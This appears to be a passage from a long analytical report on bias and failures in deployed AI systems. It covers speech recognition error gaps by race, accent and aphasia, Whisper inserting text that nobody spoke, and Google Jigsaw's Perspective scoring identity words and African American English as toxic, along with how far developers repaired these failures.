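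The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, at 41%. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The average error rate across the five systems was above 50%, too high for a usable transcript, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

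Speech recognisers of that time generally combined an acoustic model, which matched sounds to words, with a language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause in both. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that each group used, so missing words were not the problem. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers tested public ones such as GPT-2, which predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. Finally, they compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said.

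| System | Error on identical phrases, Black speakers | Error on identical phrases, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Vocabulary and grammar can't explain these differences, because both groups said the same words. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the differences came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the companies had trained those models on too little speech from Black people. But the test controlled only for wording. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and different teams had recorded them with different equipment.

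### How much recording quality explains

Some of the Black speakers came from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, where the interviewers had recorded on cassette tape. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, suspected that the tapes made the dialect seem harder to recognise than it is. They ran the Princeville interviews through Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, and got a word error rate of 56%. They then took 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town from a documentary made with professional equipment. Whisper's error rate on these was 29%, close to the 25–27% it had on interviews from two places in Georgia.

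The measured error therefore fell by almost half with the better recordings, although equipment may not explain the whole drop. People may speak more carefully to a film crew, and film editors tend to choose clips that viewers can follow.

Li and colleagues had no white speakers in their comparison, so they did not measure how much of the racial gap comes from recording quality, but the 2020 data allow a rough estimate. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington, DC, and 20% in Rochester, New York, compared with 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. When each site is weighted by its number of speakers, the racial gap is about 15 percentage points, and leaving out the Princeville tapes reduces it by about a fifth, to 12. Recording quality probably accounts for less than that reduction, because Princeville's speakers also used the most features of African American English.

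The racial gap doesn't depend on recording quality, though recording quality is a serious problem when comparing two towns. The Washington interviews were digital recordings from 2016, and their error rate was still nearly twice California's. Rochester's speakers used the fewest dialect features, and their error rate was close to that of the white speakers.

It is harder to tell whether that gap has narrowed since 2020. Whisper's error rate averaged 22% on whole interviews with Black speakers from seven collections, compared with 35% for the earlier commercial systems. But when Li and colleagues gave Whisper one utterance at a time, without the surrounding conversation, the average was 34%. The 2020 clips averaged 17 seconds, longer than single utterances but shorter than whole interviews, so some of the apparent progress may come from longer clips. The Whisper test also included no white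 speakers, so it can't show whether accuracy improved more for them.

### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues tested whether newer and larger systems close accent gaps without anyone aiming to do so. They ran eight sets of English recordings through 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 by Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. In most of these sets, people who speak English as a second language read prepared text aloud, such as short sentences, passages from *The Little Prince* or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another set covers regional accents of Britain and Ireland. The developers had not used any of these recordings in their published tests, so the developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems to them.

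For each set, the researchers subtracted the error rate for a standard accent from the rate for the accent with the highest average error rate. The standard accent was mainstream American English or, for the British and Irish set, standard southern English. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents gives a larger gap than a typical minority accent would, but it suits a study of people whose higher error rates don't show in the overall average.

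If general progress were closing the gaps, they should shrink with the release date. They did so to a statistically significant degree in only two of the eight sets:

- In one set of scripted sentences, the gap for Vietnamese speakers shrank, but even the system that did best on their accent, a later version of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio, had a gap of 10 points.
- In the British and Irish set, the gap for Irish speakers shrank over the whole period but widened again with the most recent releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, had a gap about as large as the average since 2021.

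The results from the other six sets don't prove that progress has stopped. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a slow improvement. Still, given these results, a buyer can't assume that a newer system will treat accents more evenly.

Some later systems were much worse than earlier ones. The table gives increases in word error rate for particular accents, including that of people whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language.

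| Accent | What speakers said | Earlier system | Later system | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nkore | Short sentences, second list | OpenAI Whisper large-v2 (2022) | Meta MMS (2023) | 65 |
| Nkore | Short sentences, first list | OpenAI Whisper large-v2 (2022) | Meta MMS (2023) | 45 |
| Korean | A set passage | OpenAI Whisper large-v2 (2022) | Meta MMS (2023) | 18 |
| Korean | Unscripted description of pictures | NVIDIA Canary (July 2025) | Meta Omnilingual (November 2025) | 15.4 |
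| Vietnamese | Scripted sentences | OpenAI Whisper large-v2 (2022) | Meta MMS (2023) | 12.5 |
| Nkore | *The Little Prince* | OpenAI Whisper large-v2 (2022) | NVIDIA Canary (July 2025) | 10.1 |
| Cantonese | Declaration of Human Rights | OpenAI Whisper large-v3 (2023) | Carnegie Mellon OWSM 3.1 (2024) | 6.1 |
| Irish | Scripted sentences | Google Chirp 3 (October 2025) | Meta Omnilingual (November 2025) | 5.7 |

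Each of these increases is a difference between two developers' systems, not between versions of one product, and the developers had different aims. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages and acknowledged that Whisper beat it on some standard tests. The 65-point increase in errors in 2023 would have affected Whisper's users only if they switched to MMS. The comparison still matters for fixes after release because companies sometimes replace the model underneath a product with another developer's. A company that chose the new model by its average error rate could make its service nearly useless for one group without noticing.

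The largest numbers also come from few people. The collection that includes the Nkore speakers has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per background. The unscripted test is weaker still, because it has only 22 recordings from second-language speakers, and a single recording made by one of the researchers represents the standard accent.

Metzger and colleagues also compared every system with all the earlier ones and averaged the increase in error across the pairs in which the later system did worse. The average increase was larger for the minority accent than for the standard accent in all eight sets, significantly in six. For Nkore speakers on one list of sentences, it was 14.1 points, compared with 2.7 for American speakers. For the Vietnamese speakers' scripted sentences, it was 11.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the standard accent.

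Part of this difference comes from the groups' different starting error rates. If a new system makes 20% more errors for everyone, the error rate rises by one percentage point for a group that started at 5% and by eight for a group that started at 40%. Developers may not be neglecting the second group any more than before, but its speakers still have to correct eight times as many extra mistakes.

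Developers' choice of tests helps explain why they release systems with such setbacks. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 uses of English test sets in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 were of sets designed to cover different accents. Meta used no such set for MMS or Omnilingual, which account for most of the increases in the table. Testing on a few accent sets doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. NVIDIA used three for Canary, which topped a public ranking of multilingual recognisers with an error rate of about 5%, but Canary still transcribed "salt shaker" as "sword sheikah".

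### Which features of a dialect cause errors

Two recent studies tried to identify which features of a dialect cause the errors. With that knowledge, developers could collect recordings of those features or test for them before each release.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial systems on speakers from Washington State who were Black, white, Mexican American or Yakama, a Native American people. The speakers all came from the same region and the recording quality was consistent, which avoids two weaknesses of the 2020 study.

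| System | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

Average error rates were at least as high for Mexican American and Yakama speakers as for African American speakers, who have received much more attention. IBM's system made no more errors on African American speakers than on white speakers, but far more on Mexican American speakers. Fixing only the gap between African American and white speakers that made headlines in 2020 would leave error rates high for these other groups.

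The study was published in 2025, but the researchers tested the systems in 2022, so the figures can't show how well these companies' current products work. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could shift a group's rate considerably. The five-point gap between Black and white speakers also can't show progress since 2020, when the gap was 16 points, because these speakers read single words in a fixed phrase, and people use fewer dialect features when reading a list than in conversation.

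Scott and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to how speakers pronounce vowels. For instance, some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, but the systems wrote "cot" for both. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the three features they report in detail coincided with only 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made in transcribing African American speakers.

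A much larger study points to grammar as well. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined 10,036 utterances from 223 Black speakers for two features: dropping the last consonant of a cluster ("tes" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("she happy"). They measured each feature's effect by comparing utterances with and without it, rather than comparing Black speakers with white ones.

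A missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of an utterance by about 10 to 14 points in all five systems the researchers tested. A dropped consonant made systems more likely to get that word wrong but raised the error rate of the whole utterance by about three points at most. For most systems, even that effect disappeared when the researchers counted each utterance only once. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up but did not amplify each other.

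The small effect of dropped consonants may be an underestimate. Software labeled which consonants a speaker had dropped, and its labels matched one human judge's on 64% of words and another's on 41%. The two judges agreed with each other on 60%. With so many words in the wrong category, a real difference between the categories would look smaller than it is.

These results are consistent with the 2020 study, which showed that pronunciation alone was enough to double the error rate but did not rule out an effect of grammar. In the same study, Koenecke and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor". A recogniser that assigns similar probabilities may well insert the "is" that the speaker left out. That would do little harm in a shopping list, but it would make a court transcript inaccurate.

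Mojarad and Tang's comparison of larger and smaller systems bears directly on the argument that general improvement repairs failures nobody reported.

| System | Overall error rate | Extra error when "is" or "are" is missing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training speech | 56.4% | 9.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, smaller version | 47.9% | 11.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, larger version | 42.1% | 13.0 |
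| Whisper, smallest version | 28.5% | 11.7 |

Whisper's overall error rate is about half of Kaldi's, so its users are better off. But when speakers leave out "is" or "are", the best system makes about as many extra errors as the worst. General improvement seems to have removed other errors but not these. The systems are all open models rather than current commercial services, and much larger models might do better.

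### Speakers with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves in speech. It affects about 0.06% of people. Many people with aphasia also have trouble writing and typing, so they have fewer alternatives when speech recognition fails, and a good recogniser would help them more than most users.

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI on speech from 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Every service had a higher error rate for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest error rates, at 12% with aphasia and 6% without, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17% and 9%.

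Microsoft's customers with aphasia may have got worse results than the researchers did. The default setting stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, so the researchers switched to another setting. A customer who did not know about the alternative would have lost the rest of the sentence.

Measuring errors is also harder for this group. One speaker said, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". A faithful transcript could keep every fragment or read "he wanted to, they were having a ball". Amazon's service kept fillers and broken-off words, while most of the others removed them. The same output can therefore score well or badly depending on which version the tester treats as correct, and testers seldom ask people with aphasia which they prefer. A change in how a developer tidies transcripts may also lower a system's error rate without improving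 its recognition of speech.

Mei and colleagues presented these results in June 2026, but they collected the transcripts in October 2023. Google has since released two newer versions of its model, so this outside audit can't show whether users still face the failures it found.

### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper also adds sentences that nobody said. It produces a transcript piece by piece, using both the audio and the text it has already written, so it can keep writing fluent text when there is little or no speech. In one recording, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of that right and then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Given the same recording a month later, Whisper invented a different instruction, involving egg wash.

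In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used this inconsistency to find such cases. They ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said, and checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The recordings totalled nearly 40 hours, so this is almost five cases per hour of audio. The true number may be higher, because this method misses invented text that is the same in both runs.

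The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. For example, Whisper added a knife and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella, and in other transcripts it added relatives or illnesses the speaker had not mentioned. A reader of a medical note or police transcript would have no reason to doubt such a sentence, because the surrounding words are usually accurate. Whisper invented text more often when speakers were silent for a larger share of the recording, as people with aphasia often are.

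In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran only the failed recordings through Whisper again. This kind of test can show whether old failures persist, but it can't measure repair well. Whisper's output varies between runs, so it would probably have transcribed some of the recordings without the earlier failure even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The test also could not have revealed new failures in the other 12,953 recordings.

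Later tests used audio with no speech in it, so any text Whisper produced was invented. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a 2025 study found that Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI released in November 2023, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model. The two figures come from different sets of sounds, so they don't show that the model got worse. In the 2026 test, however, large-v3 invented text more often than the much smaller Whisper small, which did so for 72.6% of clips, even though the larger model is better at recognising speech.

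Other developers' newer systems have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own system, designed to take account of uncertain audio, produced text for 4.5%. These rates are not comparable with Whisper's, but they show that a remedy exists outside OpenAI too.

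Researchers have found several remedies for Whisper. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced invented text on audio without speech by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran and cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy. But people still download the old model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reported that large-v3 still had the defect and was downloaded about 4.6 million times a month from one popular site. Users have to find and apply a remedy themselves, and, as with the British police database, most apparently don't have one.

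In September 2026, more than three years after the first tests, the downloadable model still had this failure. These tests do not show whether the newer speech recognition services that OpenAI sells over the internet still produce invented text.

Some remedies filter out the errors instead of preventing them. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the phrases Whisper most often invents, which software can delete from transcripts. This has a similar drawback to Google's blocked label, because a filter that removes "thank you for watching" will also remove it when somebody really says it.

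Another option is to put a speech detector in front of the recogniser so that silence never reaches it. This can harm people who speak quietly. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a version of Whisper whose detector discarded some audio had an error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispered speech. Another version had an error rate of 11.5% on whispered speech. The study did not test people whose voices are weak because of illness, but they could easily face the same problem.

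The same study contains the best evidence here that an unusual kind of speech need not be hard to recognise. As of November 2026, several systems, including Gemini and one from OpenAI, had error rates less than one percentage point higher on whispered speech than on normal speech. But four others left out 26–32% of the whispered words. For one of these, Qwen, the researchers traced the loss to their own installation, which had dropped the audio before it reached the model.

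### Collecting recordings or waiting for them

A developer that relies on ordinary use for training data needs the people its system serves badly to keep talking to it, and they have good reasons not to. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered". Mojarad and Tang, citing that work, note that some users also change how they speak in order to be understood. The company then receives recordings of people imitating an accent its system already recognizes, and these can't teach the system their dialect.

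For a very large service, finding and transcribing the relevant speech is a bigger obstacle than collecting enough of it. If people with aphasia used voice services as much as everyone else, they would supply 0.06% of the audio, or 600 hours out of every million. By comparison, the recordings in Koenecke and colleagues' Whisper study included only 23 hours from speakers with aphasia. But the company would not know which 600 hours came from them, and it would have no correct transcripts, because its own system transcribes these speakers badly. Human transcribers may make mistakes too. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review of 44 papers, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues warn that annotators who don't know the dialect may label it wrongly.

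The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs the Speech Accessibility Project with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project pays people with conditions that can affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, motor neurone disease and stroke, to record prompts on their own devices. Staff check the recordings and transcripts, which the project then shares with companies and researchers. This avoids the main problems with relying on recordings from ordinary use, because the project knows each speaker's condition, has a correct transcript and doesn't depend on people continuing to use a product that fails them.

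Training on collected recordings can also produce improvements that hold only for similar recordings. Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on interviews in African American English, which lowered its average error rate from 34% to 27% on other utterances from the same collection. On the Princeville film, however, the error rate rose from 29% with the original Whisper to 82% with the retrained version. The retrained version had apparently learned something about the interviews that made it fail on clearer recordings of the same dialect.

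More balanced data may not be enough to equalise results. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish-language speech recognition in which recognisers were still more accurate on some dialects than others after the researchers balanced the training data between them. Some dialects may need more examples than others to reach the same accuracy.

Collecting targeted data still looks much better than waiting, if the developer tests the result on different speakers and equipment. Such a test also needs few resources compared with training. Metzger and colleagues used recordings that linguists had already made, and any of the eight developers could have tested their systems on the same files before release.

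## Toxicity scoring: identity words and African American English in Perspective

Targeted data also helped correct a well-known failure in software that moderates online comments. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a comment from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, which Jigsaw defines as so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Each site chooses a threshold and what to do with comments that score above it. Forums that run on Discourse software, for example, could warn users before they post or send the post to a moderator. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service.

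Soon after Perspective launched in February 2017, users noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences naming certain groups. In 2019, researchers reported that it also gave high scores to tweets in African American English. Jigsaw greatly reduced the first problem within two years, but nobody appears to have shown that it fixed the second. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

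### Harmless sentences that name a group

The AI Incident Database dates the identity-word failure to 27 February 2017 (*Incident 13*). *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores that Perspective gave in August 2017 to sentences beginning "I am a".

| Rest of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| man | 0.20 |
| woman | 0.42 |
| gay man | 0.57 |
| white man | 0.66 |
| black man | 0.80 |
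| black woman | 0.85 |
| gay black woman | 0.87 |

A site that hid everything above 0.7 would have hidden the last three.

According to Google's teaching material for developers, Jigsaw had checked its raters' labels before the launch, and the labels were right. Most comments in the training data that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, because people often use these words in abuse. The data had too few harmless comments containing these words.

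*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. A program trained on such data can lower its error rate by giving higher toxicity scores to comments that contain the word.

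The Jigsaw researchers added harmless passages containing the affected words until comments with each word were toxic about as often as the average comment of the same length. This took 4,620 passages, which increased the data by less than 4%. The researchers used passages from Wikipedia articles so that nobody had to rate them all. A check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless.

They then tested the retrained program on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. Differences in false positive rates between identity words fell by 29%, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. When they instead added 4,620 random passages, the differences grew slightly, so the choice of passages mattered more than the extra data. The retrained program was a research model, not Perspective itself.

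Jigsaw used the same method on Perspective. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compared the first version with the fifth, which treated identity words more evenly. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues compared the first version with the sixth. They paired harmless sentences containing an identity word with toxic sentences without it, and measured how often Perspective gave the toxic one the higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

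| Word in the harmless sentence | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 43% | 91% |
| gay | 57% | 84% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% |
| transgender | 93% | 99% |

The first version thus scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" as more toxic than actual abuse in more than half of comparisons. The sixth version was far better but still scored these sentences too high. In about 95% of comparisons, it gave a harmless sentence with "homosexual" a higher score than a harmless sentence without it. A site with a low threshold could still have hidden many harmless sentences containing the word.

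Borkan and colleagues ran a harder test with real comments. They collected 1.8 million and had people label which groups 450,000 of them mentioned. Perspective had improved on comments shorter than 100 characters, for which Jigsaw had added the most examples, but had changed much less across comments of all lengths. Even on short comments, it had not improved for groups that had received no added examples, such as Black and Asian people, so what it learned about the word "gay" apparently did not carry over to "black".

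Outsiders also found a partial improvement. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020, it did better on the sentences that had drawn criticism but still made errors on everyday text. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives later examples, in which "You're white" scored 0.25 and "You're black" scored 0.43.

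Jigsaw's own documentation was more favourable. According to *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), the documentation reported that Perspective scored toxic English sentences above harmless ones 96–100% of the time for every identity word. The paper took this as a sign of unbiased scoring, but whether it is depends on which sentences Jigsaw compared. If both sentences in each pair contained the same identity word, even Perspective's first version would have done well. It ranked 98% of such pairs correctly for "homosexual", because the word raised the scores of harmless and toxic sentences alike.

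Jigsaw corrected much of the failure, but not all of it, in the about 20 months between the first notice and the published test of the fifth version. This is still one of the better examples of fixing a system after release, because users found the failure and Jigsaw explained its cause and published data that others could use to check the correction. But anyone at Jigsaw could have found the failure before the launch, without millions of users, by typing a dozen sentences of the form "I am a ...".

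### Tweets in African American English

In August 2019, Maarten Sap, a graduate student at the University of Washington, and his colleagues presented a study of hate speech detectors. Vanian (2019), in *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*, described how it worked:

1. The researchers took two collections, with over 100,000 tweets, that were widely used to train such detectors. Paid raters had labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or harmless.
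2. They found that the raters had often labelled ordinary phrases in African American English as offensive or hateful.
3. They trained their own models on these labels and ran them on two other collections, in which they knew or could infer the race of each tweet's author. The models repeated the raters' pattern.
4. They tested Perspective in the same way, and it also rated tweets in the dialect as toxic.

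The study's best-known figure is that tweets in African American English were twice as likely to be labelled offensive as those in standard American English. According to Jiang and Vosoughi, this figure is for models trained on the public collections, so it does not measure how Perspective's own error rates differ between the two dialects.

Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, told Vanian that the company welcomed the research and was working with Sap's team to improve its technology. He did not say where Jigsaw's raters came from or whether it would adopt any of the study's remedies, such as telling raters more about who wrote a comment. He also pointed to Jigsaw's model cards, documents that describe a model's performance and proper uses and can reveal failures without changing the model's scores.

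Two later studies tested Perspective itself. Jiang and Vosoughi asked crowd workers to judge the race of 3,000 Twitter users from their profiles, then scored up to 3,200 of each user's tweets. The distribution of scores differed significantly between Black and white users. Jiang and Vosoughi did not report the size of the difference, and with so many tweets even a tiny one would be statistically significant. They thought swearing was the main cause. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet calling immigrants "invaders" scored 0.47. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) supports this explanation. Of the comments in that study that Perspective scored high but participants did not find toxic, 82% contained profanity.

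Resende and colleagues tested Perspective and five other tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews, using a dictionary of more than 1,800 African American English expressions. The top fifth of tweets with none of these expressions scored at least 0.25 on Perspective, while the top fifth of those with one or more scored at least about 0.55. In all three kinds of text, those with more of these expressions scored higher on Perspective, even after the researchers allowed for grammar and subject matter. The results were much the same after they removed everything that contained a swear word, so swearing can't be the whole explanation for the higher scores.

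The evidence from the interviews is weaker. White interviewees from Ohio used slightly more of the dictionary's expressions per interview than Black interviewees did, so the dictionary must include many phrases that are also common among other speakers. The Twitter sample was also small, at 250 tweets in each dialect. Even so, Perspective evidently still penalised the dialect.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a different, freely downloadable program trained on comments from a public contest run by Jigsaw. Across 10,000 tweets in each dialect, its average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English, a ratio that Ghimire gives as 1.8. Its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high for African American English. It flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold between the extremes, so changing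 the threshold would not have removed the gap.

Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and did not control for swearing, so some of the difference may reflect what people wrote rather than their dialect. The dialect labels also came from another program. The test is good evidence that a model trained on Jigsaw's public data can fail in this way, but it can't show how Perspective performed in 2025.

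### When the raters make the same mistake

Jigsaw could correct the identity-word failure with more data because almost everyone agrees that "I am a gay man" is harmless. More data is a less reliable fix for African American English because the toxicity labels may be wrong.

Suppose raters wrongly mark 30% of harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, but only 10% of other harmless tweets. A program trained on a million of these labels will reproduce the raters' judgements more closely than one trained on a thousand, including their higher error rate on African American English. If the developer then tests the program on more tweets labelled by the same raters, it will look accurate because the test labels contain the same errors.

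Sap's team asked crowd workers to rate tweets by African Americans. Workers who knew who had written the tweets were significantly less likely to call certain phrases offensive. Sap told Vanian that the original raters "just didn't know the context". Perspective lacks that context too, because its only input is the text. A word that is friendly between two Black friends can be a serious insult from a stranger, so a single score for the word will be wrong in one case or the other. Giving the software the writer's race might help, but many users would reasonably object, and people could lie about it.

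Another remedy is to choose different raters. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that the same tweet can get different ratings depending on the rater's identity and beliefs. On posts in African American English, Perspective's scores matched the ratings of people with strong views about correct English more closely than the ratings of people without such views. The scores also matched white raters' ratings slightly more closely than Black raters' ratings, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

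*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared models trained on labels from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group. The model trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control model on harmless comments containing "muslim", but worse on those containing "gay" and "queer". A developer who recruits raters from one badly served group may therefore make the model worse for another.

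Something like the Wikipedia remedy might still work. Resende and colleagues suggest adding African American English expressions to training data, and a developer could start with text that is very likely harmless, such as the film reviews they collected. But Jigsaw's added examples had helped mainly with comments that resembled them, and film reviews are unlike the arguments and jokes in which moderation matters most. Someone who knows the dialect would have to judge which of those are abusive.

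Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's raters were. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, researchers could therefore measure the difference in scores between dialects but could not tell how much of it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### Scores that changed without notice

Comparing studies from different years is not a sound way to check for a repair, because Perspective's scores for the same text change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 short passages that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 passages went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

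Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime. It announced some updates to an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Users could not keep an older version. One set of results fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop.

The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models partly by Perspective's toxicity scores for their output. Its operators had scored the models at different times and so with different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output, 24 rankings changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001, for example, rose from 35th to 23rd.

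A general fall in scores could easily look like a fix for the dialect failure. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English scored above 0.5 in 2020, compared with 20 of 100 other harmless tweets. After retraining, the numbers are 20 and 10. The gap in error rates has halved, but the scores of abusive tweets may have fallen too. If a site then lowers its threshold to catch as much abuse as before, the old gap could return.

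The studies show that the failure persisted after 2019, but not whether it grew or shrank. Resende and colleagues used tweets from a collection that Sap's team had also used, but they did not compare their scores with the earlier ones. A fair comparison of Perspective's versions needs old and new scores for the same tweets in both dialects, and abusive tweets to show what the new version misses.

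Unannounced retraining may also have fixed some errors. Many of the passages whose rating changed from toxic to non-toxic contained the words "black", "white" or "sex", so Jigsaw may have extended its identity-word correction to groups it had missed in 2019. But Pozzobon and colleagues did not check how many of those passages were harmless, and the new version might simply have given lower scores overall. Jigsaw did not publish a comparison of the two versions, which could have shown whether it had made this repair.

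### What the closure leaves open

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". The company will not help customers move to another service, and its announcement does not mention the known failures. Perspective will close more than seven years after Sap's team reported the dialect failure.

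Closing Perspective ends its false positives, but its users benefit only if the replacement makes fewer mistakes. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's contest data, and its developers warn of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so its scores could also change without notice. Some newer open models, such as Llama Guard, let customers write their own definition of what to block. That could help a site that understands its users' dialect, but each site would have to test its own definition.

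Perspective's mistakes may also persist in other systems. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English, which could make the models worse at understanding the dialect and may affect how chatbots judge people who use it.

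Researchers can't test Perspective on new sentences after 31 December. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, and others can reanalyse those scores. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and the instructions it gave raters. If Jigsaw releases the old versions, researchers could score the same tweets with each one and find out whether the dialect gap ever narrowed.

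Jigsaw also leaves failures in other languages unfixed, and some of these failures let abuse through. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

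## Content moderation at Meta in less-served languages

A website that relied on Perspective would have let the Hindi insult through. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until October 2021, has missed much worse content in countries where people were being killed. It has also removed a lot of harmless speech.

Meta uses classifiers to find much of the content it removes. These programs estimate how likely a post is to break Meta's rules and, depending on the estimate, remove the post or send it to a human reviewer. Like Perspective, they learn from labelled posts, so good detection in Burmese requires many labelled Burmese posts and reviewers who can read them.

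Suppose people write a million posts in some language, and 1,000 of them are hate speech. A good classifier might catch 90% of the hate speech and wrongly remove 0.1% of everything else. It would leave up 100 hateful posts and take down about 1,000 harmless ones. A weak classifier that catches 60% and wrongly removes 0.5% would leave up 400 hateful posts and take down about 5,000 harmless ones. With no classifier, nothing harmless comes down automatically, but all 1,000 hateful posts stay up until somebody reports them.

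Speakers of a badly served language can therefore suffer from both failures at once. Moving the threshold only trades one for the other.

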